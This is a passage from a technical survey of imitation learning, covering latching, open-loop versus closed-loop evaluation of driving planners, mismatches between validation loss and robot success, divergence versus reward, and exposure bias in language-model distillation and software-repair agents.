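Suppose the expert pulls the correct lever 90% of the time and each of the other four 2.5% of the time, and that 30% of the signals are false. A learner trained on recordings of the expert pulls lever 1 at random and receives the signal "wrong". It treats the pull as though the expert had made it. If lever 1 is correct, the chance of this pull and signal is $0.9\times0.3=0.27$. For each other lever, the chance is $0.025\times0.7=0.0175$ if that lever is correct. The learner therefore gives lever 1 a probability of 79%, despite the signal, and pulls it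 again. Swamy and colleagues call this *latching*. The learner's own random pull carries no information about which lever is correct, so it should have compared only 0.3 with 0.7, which gives lever 1 a probability of about 10%.

With this expert, the learner escapes only if fewer than about 2.3% of signals are false, because only then do repeated signals outweigh repeated pulls. If the expert chose correctly just half the time, the limit would be about 13%, because each pull would be weaker evidence. In simulations, Swamy and colleagues found sharp boundaries of this kind between settings where the recording-trained learner matched the expert and settings where it was still pulling its first lever after 2,000 steps and was right in only one run out of five. A learner that discounted its own past actions matched the expert wherever the signals carried any information.

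They prove a general version of this separation, assuming that a long enough history eventually reveals what the expert knows and that early mistakes are recoverable. For learners trained on their own rollouts, the average return gap per step in a very long run depends only on the error that remains late in the run. For learners trained on recordings, the bound adds up the errors from every step, including early steps where the history has not yet revealed what the expert knows, and on some tasks the gap is that large.

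In two control tasks, they hid a simulated body's target running speed from the learner. Giving the learner its last five steps lowered the reward from behavior cloning but caused no sharp decline with DAgger. They argue that remedies using only recordings, including the method of Wen and colleagues, cannot have strong guarantees in this setting. The drone results are consistent with this but also show that training on rollouts may not be enough, because history can replace missing information only if the learner has at some point observed it. The drone's camera covered 73 degrees, and in 26% to 36% of its decisions the learner was flying somewhere it could not see or had no valid depth reading for, compared with 3.7% for the expert.

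### Scoring against recorded driving or letting the car drive

Researchers on self-driving cars call a test against recordings *open-loop* and a test in rollouts *closed-loop*.

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 networks to steer in CARLA and compared their squared steering errors on recorded driving with their success in 25 trips. Among the half of the models with the lowest error, the correlation between low error and success in an unfamiliar town was only 0.39. Leaving out the worst models tends to weaken a correlation, but an engineer would be choosing among the better ones anyway. One network crashed in every trial, typically by mistiming a turn or turning the wrong way, while another with a similar error completed most of its trips.

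The correlation rose to 0.54 when the validation data included disturbances to the steering, and to 0.77 when it included views from cameras pointing 30 degrees to each side. Like the shifted images in ALVINN's training data, these views test what the network would do away from the expert's path. On the original data, counting the steps where the error exceeded a set fraction of the expert's steering angle raised the correlation to 0.64. In 12 comparisons, this measure identified the best driver 10 times and squared error 6 times.

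A larger comparison uses nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded human driving. *NuPlan* (2021) defines an open-loop test and two closed-loop tests, one in which the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements and one in which they react. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) scored eight methods from 0 to 100 on 1,118 scenarios. The open-loop score measures how closely a planner predicts the human's path over eight seconds. The closed-loop scores measure safety, progress and comfort over 15 seconds of driving, not divergence from the human.

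| Planner | Open-loop | Closed-loop, recorded traffic | Closed-loop, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| GC-PGP (learned) | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| IDM (rules) | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid (rules and learning) | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| Replay of the human's drive | 100 | 94 | 80 |

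IDM, a rule more than twenty years old, follows the center of the lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead. It was the worst at predicting what the human driver did, but it drove better than every purely learned planner. PlanCNN drove best among the learned planners, even though its predictions were the least accurate of that group. It was also the only one that received no information about the car's own motion, which Dauner and colleagues suggest as a possible reason for this result.

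A simple version of their own learned planner allows a more direct test of the shortcut. With only the car's current motion as input, the planner scored 69 in open loop and 51 in closed loop with reactive traffic. Adding the previous two seconds of motion raised the open-loop score to 72 and lowered the closed-loop score to 38. When the planner also received the center line of its route, adding the same history raised the open-loop score from 85 to 86 and left the closed-loop score at 54. The shortcut did less harm once the planner had a better source of information, as it would for a car that could see the traffic light perfectly.

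*Towards learning-based planning* (2024) reports the same reversal on nuPlan, with learned planners ahead in open-loop tests and IDM ahead in closed-loop ones. Data augmentation and closed-loop training did not remove the gap in its experiments. It also warns that IDM may have an unfair advantage in reactive traffic, because a similar rule controls the other cars. That advantage does not seem to explain the whole gap, since IDM also led the learned planners in recorded traffic, though by only three points over PlanCNN.

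PDM-Hybrid shows that the open-loop score can improve without the driving improving. It takes the path planned by PDM-Closed and uses a learned network to adjust only the part more than two seconds ahead. This doubled the open-loop score, from 42 to 84, but left both closed-loop scores unchanged, because the simulator's controller uses only the first two seconds of the path before the planner updates it.

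## Poor predictions with good rollouts, and misleading divergences

A learner can predict the expert's actions poorly and still perform well, because some wrong predictions don't affect what happens next and others are about choices the expert makes at random. On-policy divergence can also mislead. A learner can behave like the expert in almost every run but still lose a lot of reward, and it can lose no reward despite taking a completely different route.

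### Two buttons for one lift

Suppose a delivery robot calls a lift that has two identical buttons. The expert presses the upper one nine times out of ten, and the learner picks one at random. The learner's choice matches the expert's only half the time, but the lift comes either way, so the learner and the expert have the same state distribution and the divergence is zero.

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement*, give the example of robot hands with more joints than a movement needs, where countless combinations of forces produce the same change in pose. They prove that if learner and expert act in the same world, their disagreement splits exactly into two parts:

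$$\mathrm{KL}(s,a)=\mathrm{KL}(s,s')+\mathrm{KL}(a\mid s,s')$$

All three terms are learner-to-expert KL divergences. The left side compares how often each state-action pair occurs, and $\mathrm{KL}(s,s')$ compares how often each transition from $s$ to $s'$ occurs. The last term compares the actions that the two policies use to make the same transition, and it is zero if only one action can produce each transition. For the lift, the left side is $0.5\ln(0.5/0.9)+0.5\ln(0.5/0.1)\approx0.51$. The transitions are identical, so the last term accounts for the full 0.51.

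Disagreement about actions therefore limits the divergence between states in one direction only. Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023), in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, prove that

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(d_{\hat\pi},d_{\pi^*}\big)\ \le\ \frac1H\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}(H-t)\,k_t$$

where $k_t$ is the average KL divergence between the two policies' action probabilities in the states that the learner reaches at step $t$. The weight $H-t$ makes early disagreements count most. If the robot faced a pair of identical buttons at each of 100 steps, the right side would be about 26 and the left side zero.

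The same state can yield different rewards. A hand can hold a cup in the same pose with a light grip or a tight one, but the tight grip uses more power. Yang and colleagues note that the reward in many tasks depends on the action as well as the state. In those tasks, an engineer has to compare state-action pairs.

### An accurate learner that copies badly

Suppose the expert turns left at a junction in 60% of runs and right in the other 40%, for no reason the learner could observe. One learner always turns left. Another turns left at random 60% of the time, as the expert does, so its choice matches the expert's with probability $0.6^2+0.4^2=0.52$.

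| | Always left | Left 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-data accuracy | 60% | 52% |
| Log loss on expert data | infinite | 0.67 |
| Total variation after the turn | 0.4 | 0 |

Accuracy ranks the perfect copy second because it is highest when a learner always picks the expert's most likely action. The recordings are adequate, since the log loss computed from them ranks the two learners correctly. Log loss is lowest when a learner's probabilities equal the expert's.

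Squared error on continuous actions favors another kind of bad copy, one that leaves out the expert's random variation. If the expert's steering angle varies unpredictably around straight ahead with a standard deviation of one degree, a learner that always steers straight has a mean squared error of 1. A perfect copy, which draws its own random angle from the same distribution each time, has an error of 2.

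### A robot that moves a chess king

Kripner and Straka (2026), in *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, trained a robot arm to move a chess king between two squares named in a written instruction, such as e4 and a5. They started from $\pi_{0.5}$, one of the pretrained policies in Cowling's study, and used the same type of arm. They ran most of their experiments in a simulator, where a scripted expert supplied the demonstrations and each policy attempted 1,000 moves.

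With 100 demonstrations, the validation loss was lowest after about 2,000 updates and more than doubled by the end of training, while the success rate rose from zero to 10%. No policy succeeded before about 4,000 updates, whatever the amount of data, so stopping at the lowest loss would have meant choosing a policy that never completed a move. Cowling found that the loss of flow-matching policies like this one can rise while their actions improve.

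The error in the predicted actions fell throughout training, so it would not have led an engineer to stop early. But it hardly distinguished good policies from bad ones. After about 79,000 updates, the error was between 22 and 24 mm for every dataset size from 100 to 10,000 demonstrations, while success rates ranged from 8% to 48%.

An arm that actually missed by 22 mm during the grasp would almost never succeed, because the king's base is 20 mm wide and a grasp a few millimeters off its axis topples the piece. Much of the measured error is therefore probably harmless. The scripted expert varied its tempo and aiming errors between demonstrations, so no policy could have predicted exactly where the recorded gripper would be at a given moment. An error averaged over the whole movement would then not show whether the gripper was accurate to the few millimeters that the grasp requires. Kripner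 and Straka did not test this explanation.

A flaw in the comparison could account for part of the mismatch. The study measured loss and action error on networks trained at a constant learning rate, but measured success after a *cool-down*, in which the rate falls to zero over the last tenth of training. With 10,000 demonstrations, the cool-down raised success from 29% to 60%. This difference cannot explain why the loss was lowest so early in training, because policies whose training ended at that point failed every time even after a cool-down. The study covers one task with one training run per setting, and a 10% success rate is still poor. The results are good evidence against selecting policies by validation loss, but they do not show that a policy with a high loss can be reliable.

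In *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference between loss and action error on real two-armed robots. They trained policies on 7,000 hours of demonstrations and tested them on throwing away bottles, loading a dish rack and turning mugs upright, with 50 trials per task. Validation loss had no significant correlation with success, and in one case it fell and then rose while performance kept improving. Action error on held-out data correlated with success more strongly than training loss did.

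The two studies disagree about action error, perhaps because they varied different things. Allshire and colleagues mainly compared policies that differed in architecture, batch size and length of training, while the chess policies differed in the amount of training data. Allshire and colleagues also warn that using fewer denoising steps can lower action error without improving performance on the robot. Fewer steps probably leave the output closer to the average of the plausible actions, which minimizes expected squared error in the steering example.

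### Studies in which loss and reward agree

In some settings, a lower loss does reliably bring more reward. Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games*, trained networks of many sizes by behavior cloning on eight Atari games and on NetHack, a difficult dungeon game. For each budget of computation, they found the network size with the lowest held-out log loss $L$ and related that loss to the average return $R$ in rollouts. In every game, the return rose smoothly as the loss fell, following

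$$R=\Big(a\,(1/L)^{\delta}+b\Big)^{-1}$$

with constants $a$, $b$ and $\delta$ fitted to each game.

For each game, the learners shared one architecture and differed only in size and amount of training. They all imitated a single expert that could produce as much data as the researchers wanted, which was about a billion recorded steps per Atari game and up to 55 billion for NetHack. Tuyls and colleagues also chose games that award points frequently, and they say that game scores in general need not improve smoothly. Their curve includes only the best network at each compute budget. It therefore predicts how more computation will affect one design, but gives little help in choosing between two designs with similar losses.

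Even here, the fitted laws for 40 billion steps of NetHack data predict the lowest loss at 138 million parameters but the highest return at 32 million.

The Atari learners nearly all reached their experts' returns, but the NetHack curve levels off well below the expert's score. The best learner scored 7,784 points with the standard test character, while the expert's recordings averaged 17,274. The expert is a program that keeps track of earlier events in the game, and the learner's loss kept improving as its memory grew to 4,096 steps. Tuyls and colleagues therefore suspect that missing information is one cause of the plateau.

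Driving shows a similar pattern. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* found that planners with better open-loop scores often drove worse, but it compared different kinds of planners. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) scaled up a single kind of model and found that failures in closed-loop tests fell as a power law of training computation, much as the open-loop loss did. The researchers first adjusted every model to roughly the same assertiveness, which matters because a car can avoid failures by barely moving.

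More data for a fixed design does not always have this effect. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) trained a network to play Klask, a tabletop game in which each player moves a peg to knock a ball into the opponent's goal. With 60 times as many demonstrations, the share of variation in the expert's actions that the network could predict rose from 44% to 67%, but its play stayed about 0.015 goals per episode behind the expert's at every data size. The network had only two layers of 64 units and did not grow with the data, unlike the networks for Atari and NetHack. The gap is also small and its confidence intervals overlap, so the study could have missed a modest improvement.

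The researchers also trained a network on human play and plotted where its peg went. The network had learned to follow the ball, but its peg gathered along the walls, where the human players' pegs did not go. The plot is direct evidence of on-policy divergence, which a score alone would not have provided.

### From divergence to reward

Let $G(\tau)$ be the total reward of a trajectory, and let $R$ now be the difference between the highest and lowest possible totals. Then

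$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\sum_\tau G(\tau)\big(\mathbb P^{\pi^*}(\tau)-\mathbb P^{\hat\pi}(\tau)\big)\ \le\ R\;\mathrm{TV}\big(\mathbb P^{\pi^*},\mathbb P^{\hat\pi}\big)$$

The sum is largest when every trajectory that is more likely under the expert than under the learner earns the highest total and every other trajectory earns the lowest. The expert's probability of producing a trajectory in the first group exceeds the learner's by exactly the total variation.

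Suppose the expert carries parcels along a corridor and drops one in ten. A delivery scores 1 point, a dropped parcel scores 0, and rolling down the stairs onto someone scores −1,000, so the range $R$ is 1,001.

| Learner | Total variation | Limit on return gap | Actual return gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the expert, but rolls down the stairs in one run in 1,000 | 0.001 | 1.001 | 1.0009 |
| Uses another corridor and drops one parcel in ten | 1 | 1,001 | 0 |
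| Uses the expert's corridor and never drops a parcel | 0.1 | 100.1 | −0.1 |

The most faithful learner is by far the worst at the task. Its divergence is only 0.001, but this lowers its average return by more than the expert's entire average return. An engineer who ran it 100 times would have about a 90% chance of never seeing the fall, and any estimate from so few runs would be too noisy to reveal a divergence of 0.001. The learner in the other corridor has a return gap of zero but the largest possible divergence, so the converse of the inequality fails.

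Average return can also hide rare disasters. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* points out that matching how often the expert visits each state-action pair guarantees the same expected return but not the same return distribution. If the Wasserstein distance between the two return distributions is at most $\varepsilon$, the expected returns differ by at most $\varepsilon$, but the averages over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs can differ by as much as $\varepsilon/\alpha$. For the robot that falls down the stairs, $\varepsilon$ is only about 1, but its return averages −1,000 over the worst thousandth of its runs, while the expert's averages zero.

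A stricter criterion would require a small total variation between the return distributions, but meeting it can take an impractical amount of data. The same work constructs a task for which $(|S|-1)^{H-1}-1$ demonstrations are not enough, even though the learner knows the dynamics and the reward. With 11 states and 5 steps, the expected total variation is still at least 0.18 after 9,999 demonstrations.

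Divergence does equal a loss of reward for one particular reward function. Let $d_h$ be a policy's distribution of state-action pairs at step $h$, and consider every reward $r$ that pays between 0 and 1 at each step. Then

$$\max_{r}\ \big|J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\hat\pi)\big|=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathrm{TV}\big(d_h^{\pi^*},d_h^{\hat\pi}\big)$$

The reward that produces the maximum is 1 for each pair that the expert visits more often than the learner, and 0 for the rest. For the robot in the other corridor, this reward is 1 in the usual corridor. A small divergence limits the loss under every reward between 0 and 1, so an engineer who doesn't know the reward has good reason to want one. If the engineer knows that both corridors are acceptable, they can ignore the part of the divergence that comes from the choice of corridor.

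### Learners that earn more than their experts

A learner can outperform its expert even if it never trains on the task's reward. In *Imitation Learning from Observation through Optimal Transport*, Chang, Fujimoto and colleagues (2023) trained simulated bodies to reduce the Wasserstein distance between their own state transitions and an expert's. On a two-legged running task, learners that had seen a single expert run earned 1.05 times the expert's average return. A perfect copy would have matched the expert's average, so the extra reward is evidence that the learners diverged from the expert.

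Chess shows how such a gain can arise. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained language-model-style networks to predict the next move in online games, each using only games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. It then varied the *temperature* at which the networks chose moves. At a temperature of 1, a network samples from its learned probabilities, and near zero it almost always plays the most likely move. Near zero, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500.

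Zhang and colleagues prove that exact imitation cannot outperform the best expert if all the experts face the same positions and are equally likely to supply each recorded move. Under these simple assumptions, a network that matches the experts' combined probabilities earns the average of their rewards, which cannot exceed the best expert's reward.

Lowering the temperature works like taking a vote among the players. Suppose that in some position each player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of six worse moves, each 10% of the time. A faithful copy also finds the best move 40% of the time, but a copy at zero temperature always plays it. This helps only if the players make different mistakes. If 45% of them made the same mistake, the zero-temperature copy would make it every time.

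The network trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that those players' moves were too similar for voting to help, and they measured less variety in that dataset than in the other two. This explanation is tentative because they could measure variety only in positions that occur often, which excludes most of the middle of the game.

The learner that always turns left is the faithful copy run at zero temperature. Its accuracy and divergence are the same whether the expert's right turns are mistakes or the expert is a guard who alternates between two buildings. In the first case the learner gets more reward than the expert, and in the second it leaves one building unguarded.

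### Fidelity or reward

If the aim is fidelity, doing better than the expert is an error. A chess program that serves as a practice partner for a 1000-rated player should make the blunders that such players make. If every simulated driver turned left at a junction where 60% of real drivers do, the left-hand road would carry two-thirds more traffic than it should, and the right-hand road would carry none. On-policy divergence suits these uses, while measuring reward can favor the wrong learner. *Pixels to Play* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning can produce superhuman play in video games, but that its style often differs markedly from a human's.

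When the goal is to do well at a task whose reward the engineer can measure, the return in rollouts and a separate count of the worst outcomes are more direct scores. A large divergence is then a reason to watch the rollouts before trusting the return. For example, a reward that counts deliveries may not penalize blocking a fire exit, which the expert would have avoided without being told.

*Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning* (2020) argues for measuring similarity to the expert directly when nobody can write down the reward. Similarity is a sensible substitute for reward only if the expert is competent. Belkhale and colleagues define a dataset's quality as the negative of the divergence that remains after training on it. By that definition, demonstrations from someone who drops every parcel would be high quality if a learner could copy them exactly.

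Choosing which features to compare allows some compromise between the two aims. If an engineer compares only whether each parcel arrived, the robot that takes the other corridor has a divergence of zero. If the engineer also compares the route, the divergence rises to 1. Leaving out the route is safe only if the engineer is sure that the other corridor has nothing in it that matters, such as a wet floor or a ward of sleeping patients.

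## The same gap in language models

A language model writes text one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of one. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, treat this as imitation learning. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition rule adds that token to the end of the text. The expert is whoever wrote the training text. That may be people, or it may be a larger model, as in *distillation*, where engineers train a small model to imitate a large one. (Papers on distillation call the expert the teacher and the learner the student.)

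In ordinary training, a language model predicts each token of the expert's text from the expert's own preceding tokens. This method, called *teacher forcing*, is behavior cloning with the log loss. Expert-data error is then the average log loss on held-out text, which many papers report as *perplexity*, the exponential of that average. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has a perplexity of 37.5 on a set of Wikipedia articles, about the same as guessing among 37 or 38 equally likely tokens at each step.

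Even a perfect copy of a human writer has a positive log loss, as does a perfect copy of any expert that acts at random. Arora and colleagues therefore measure the KL divergence from expert to learner at each token, which differs from the log loss only by a constant and is zero for a perfect copy.

A language model is trained only on the expert's text, but when it generates text, it predicts each token from tokens it has produced. This mismatch, usually called *exposure bias*, is the covariate shift that Pomerleau dealt with in ALVINN. One odd sentence puts the model in a state that the training text may not cover, where it is more likely to write another odd sentence.

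### Known dynamics and permanent mistakes

A robot's engineers do not know exactly how the world will respond to an action. With text they do, and anyone can restore a state by pasting in the same words. If the expert is also a model, it can give its probability for every possible next token in any state the learner reaches. The divergence between whole texts is a sum over steps, as it is for trajectories of states, and here the two models' probabilities give each term directly:

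$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathbb P^{\hat\pi},\mathbb P^{\pi^*}\big)=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb E_{s_t\sim\hat\pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat\pi(\cdot\mid s_t),\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

To estimate the on-policy divergence, an engineer has the learner generate text and compares the probabilities that the learner and the expert assign to the next token at each position. This requires no bins, density models or classifiers, and the estimate for a perfect copy is exactly zero in any sample. The method does not work with a human expert, who cannot supply these probabilities, or with a commercial model whose provider keeps them private.

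Knowing the dynamics does not help the learner return to the expert's states, though. A car on the shoulder can return to the lane, but a wrong token stays in the text. The total variation distance between the learner's texts and the expert's therefore cannot shrink as the texts get longer. The model can still repair its argument by writing that the last step was wrong and continuing correctly, but the error remains part of the state.

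An exact divergence between texts also counts many harmless differences. Suppose the learner's word choice differs from the expert's by a KL of 0.01 per token. Over 1,000 tokens, the KL adds up to 10, which allows a total variation above 0.999. A careful reader might then tell almost all of the learner's texts from the expert's, even if both are equally good.

An *agent*, here a language model that runs commands and reads the results, is closer to a robot. The results become part of the state, and a deleted file may stay deleted whatever the model writes next.

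### Excess accumulated error

To isolate exposure bias, Arora and colleagues compare the learner's error after its own text with its error after the expert's. For texts of length $l$, let

$$E(l)=\sum_{t=1}^{l}\mathbb E_{s_t\sim\pi^*}\big[k(s_t)\big],\qquad R(l)=\sum_{t=1}^{l}\mathbb E_{s_t\sim\hat\pi}\big[k(s_t)\big]$$

where $k(s)$ is the KL divergence from the expert's next-token probabilities to the learner's after the text $s$. The *excess accumulated error* is

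$$\frac{R(l)-E(l)}{E(l)}\times100\%$$

If the divergences add up to 10 over texts the expert wrote and 13 over texts the learner wrote, the excess is 30%. Both sums compare the same two models and differ only in which of them wrote the preceding text.

The numerator is what Laskey calls covariate shift, the error added when the learner's own states replace the expert's, measured here by KL instead of by counting disagreements. It can be negative even when the learner strays from the expert's states, as in the ditch example, so it is not a distance between state distributions.

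Arora and colleagues used the smallest GPT-2 as the learner. They used a second GPT-2, with extra training on Wikipedia articles, as the expert because a human author cannot supply probabilities. The learner continued 20,000 passages from their first 50 tokens, each to a length of at most 512 tokens. The researchers varied only the *decoding method*, the rule for choosing tokens from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, and beam search keeps the five most likely partial texts. Top-k sampling draws from the 100 most likely tokens, and top-p sampling draws from the smallest set whose probabilities add up to 0.94.

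| Decoding method | Excess accumulated error | Repetition of four-token sequences (0 to 1) | Different tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 70% | 0.81 | 10,966 |
| Greedy | 61% | 0.90 | 7,833 |
| Top-p sampling | 49% | 0.22 | 22,582 |
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 39% | 0.19 | 23,729 |
| Top-k sampling | 35% | 0.17 | 26,251 |
| Sampling, temperature 1.2 | 25% | 0.16 | 25,225 |
| Human text | | 0.03 | 28,739 |

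Every row except the last comes from the same network, so these rows all have the same error on expert data. No one could have predicted from a held-out score that greedy decoding would continue an article on a naval blockade by repeating one sentence about 23 December over and over.

However, the lowest excess does not identify the most faithful copy. At a temperature of 1, the model samples from the probabilities it learned, while a temperature of 1.2 makes its text more random. In the same article, the sample at 1.2 included an invented "Battle of Camp Amish". The measure also fails to detect divergence that comes from the decoding method alone. A learner with the expert's exact probabilities has $k(s)=0$ after any text, so its excess error $R-E$ is zero even if greedy decoding makes it write the same answer every time.

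Arora and colleagues also report that perplexity correlates almost perfectly with the average error on expert text (0.9997) but only weakly with the average error on the learner's own text (0.40). They computed these correlations across different text lengths for one model. The result shows that perplexity does not track how drift grows along a text, but a model with lower perplexity may still drift less than one with higher perplexity.

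The excess grew nearly in proportion to length, so the total error grew nearly quadratically, as in Ross and Bagnell's worst case. But the total was far below the worst-case limit of $l$ times $E(l)$. At 512 tokens, the excess was 25% to 70%, and it would have been 51,100% if the total had reached that limit.

### Values from 2026

*Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured the excess for small models trained to imitate larger ones at answering questions about images. It used 1,000 held-out examples with answers longer than 100 tokens. Under ordinary fine-tuning and standard distillation, the excess rose quickly and then stayed at around 30%. A constant 30% excess means the total error is 1.3 times the baseline at any length, so it grows only linearly.

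The contrast with the rising curve in the 2022 study may come from the task. An image and a question constrain the answer throughout, while GPT-2 was given only an opening passage. The models also differ in age and training, so the two studies cannot show which factor matters.

Chen and colleagues then changed the training so that, at each position in the training text, the learner drew four candidate tokens from its own probabilities and was trained to match the expert's prediction of what should follow each one. This exposed the learner to its own choices for one step without having it write whole answers. The excess stayed between −10% and 10%. It was negative early in the answers, where the learner agreed with the expert more after its own words than after the expert's.

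*DistillLens* (Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues, 2026) reduced the excess while training only on fixed text, none of it written by the learner. The learner learns to match predictions read from the expert's intermediate layers as well as its final output.

Because the measure is a ratio, it can also improve when the learner gets worse. If a change in training raises the two sums from 10 and 13 to 15 and 18, the excess falls from 30% to 20%, even though the learner agrees less with the expert on both kinds of text. An engineer should therefore report $R$ along with the percentage.

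Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026), in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, make this comparison by splitting the learner's error on its own text into its error on the expert's text plus the difference between the two errors. They compared two kinds of training target: a *soft label*, which is the expert's full set of probabilities for the next token, and a *hard label*, which is one token drawn from those probabilities. Soft labels carry more information, but mixing in hard labels gave better results. The mixture increased the learner's error on the expert's text but reduced the difference between the two errors by a larger amount. When a 3-billion-parameter model imitated a 7-billion-parameter one, its average score on four reasoning tests rose from 51.9 with soft labels to 53.6 with a fixed mixture and 55.2 with the best variant.

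### Drift in agents that repair software

Computing excess accumulated error requires an expert that gives probabilities. Lauffer's *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*, a post from the AI company Scale, describes a measure that needs only the text of the runs. The agents repair bugs in existing software over many turns, issuing a command and reading the result in each turn. The learners had trained on runs by an expert model.

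Lauffer samples a set of runs from each policy, with a little randomness in the choice of tokens so that the runs differ. The history up to each turn of each run becomes one text, which an *embedding model* converts into a vector. Texts with similar content get vectors that are close together. At each turn, Lauffer fits one Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution in many dimensions, to the expert's vectors and another to the learner's, then computes the distance between the two Gaussians.

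One of the two distances is KL divergence. The other is a version of the Fréchet distance between Gaussians, which is a kind of Wasserstein distance and should not be confused with the Fréchet distance between two paths. With means $m_1,m_2$ and covariances $S_1,S_2$, the standard form is

$$d^2=\lVert m_1-m_2\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\Big(S_1+S_2-2\big(S_1^{1/2}S_2S_1^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big)$$

In one dimension, $d^2$ is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. Suppose the expert's vectors have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 at every turn. If the learner's vectors have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1 at turn 5, then $d^2=0.25$. If they have mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1.2 at turn 20, then $d^2=2.25+0.04=2.29$.

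Both distances grew steadily from turn to turn, and the curves for learners with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters were very similar. Runs by a single policy also spread out over time, so Lauffer computed the divergence within a pool of expert runs as a baseline, which stayed comparatively close to zero. The growth is therefore good evidence that the learners' runs moved away from the expert's.

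The curve does not show how much of the drift was harmful. Lauffer notes that an agent can approach a bug differently from the expert without making an outright mistake, and the rest of the run will then differ too. One early choice can also keep the curve rising, as at the fork in the road, because opening a different file changes everything the agent reads afterwards. Leaving out finished runs would distort the comparison at late turns, as with simulations that stop early.

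### Do errors have to compound exponentially?

Critics of next-token prediction sometimes argue that long texts are bound to go wrong. If each token independently has probability $e$ of being a mistake, the probability that a text of $n$ tokens contains no mistakes is $(1-e)^n$. With $e=0.001$, this probability is 37% for 1,000 tokens and about 1 in 22,000 for 10,000 tokens.

The arithmetic is right, but it gives the probability that a text contains no mistakes. To conclude that the text fails, one must also assume that every mistake matters and that the model can't repair any of them.

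*The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* challenges the assumption that every mistake matters. It calls a position a *bridge* if the next token must be exact, such as a plus sign in a derivation, and a *garden* if several tokens would work, such as "excellent" or "great" in a conversation. If 2% of 10,000 tokens are bridges and the model errs at one bridge in a thousand, it gets all 200 right 82% of the time.

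Wang and colleagues define the two kinds of position by imagining that one token is forced into the expert's text at a given point and the expert writes everything else. The sensitivity of that point is how much this increases the learner's disagreement with the expert. This is recoverability applied to single tokens, measured by later disagreement instead of lost reward. In small artificial languages, where they could compute sensitivity exactly, it was highest at points where the meaning was decided. The evidence for real text is less direct. Giving hard labels more weight where the expert was confident helped, and reversing that rule hurt.

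The assumption about repair matters just as much. Suppose the learner goes off track with probability 0.001 at each token and gets back on track with probability 0.009 at each token after that. The share of its tokens written off track then levels off at

$$\frac{0.001}{0.001+0.009}=10\%$$

however long the text. If it never gets back, the share approaches 100%. This is the difference between the shoulder and the ditch, although in text "back on track" can mean only that the content is sound again.

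Arora and colleagues list three earlier experiments on whether this happens. Two found that exposure bias harms generated text. The third, by He and others in 2019, found that language models have a *self-recovering* ability that cancels the effect of exposure bias. Arora and colleagues object that all three used an informal definition of exposure bias. Their own curve for GPT-2 rises, which suggests that recovery was incomplete.

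The plateau that Chen and colleagues found is consistent with recovery but does not prove it. Suppose the learner's divergence is 0.10 per token while it is on track. It would show a 30% excess if it were off track 10% of the time with a divergence of 0.40 there, since $0.9\times0.10+0.1\times0.40=0.13$. It would show the same excess if it never recovered but its divergence off track was only 0.13. In both cases the error per token stops growing, which contradicts runaway compounding over the lengths they tested.

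Exponential failure is not inevitable in theory either, because Foster and colleagues' guarantee for the log loss need not worsen with length. But a small model often can't represent the large model it imitates, and then Rohatgi and Block's result on error amplification is more relevant.

### A model's own mistakes in its context

In *Backtracking When It Strays*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied how a learner's earlier text affects later predictions in mathematical reasoning. They compared the learner's next-token probabilities after its own partial solutions with its probabilities after the expert's partial solutions. The KL divergence between them grew with the length of the text. The divergence grew similarly for the expert's predictions, and the researchers concluded that the expert also becomes a poor guide after flawed text, a problem they call *reversed exposure bias*.

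The growth by itself is weak evidence of damage. Two correct solutions to the same problem also differ more as they get longer, so the predictions that follow them differ more too. Comparing expert solutions with each other, as Lauffer does, would help separate damage from the differences expected between correct solutions.

Wang and colleagues also report that the learner gives its own tokens higher probabilities than the expert does, and take this as a sign that the expert offers no positive guidance. But any learner that differs from the expert will do this on average, because the average difference in log probability over tokens sampled from the learner is the KL divergence from learner to expert, which is positive whenever the two differ.

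In the training experiment, which is more relevant here, the learner writes a solution step by step and the expert scores each step by the probability it gives to the tokens. Lower scores are allowed where the expert is uncertain. When a score falls below the limit, the procedure goes back to the step with the sharpest drop and has the expert take over from the start of that step. The training text keeps the learner's flawed steps, followed by a word such as "However" and the expert's correction.

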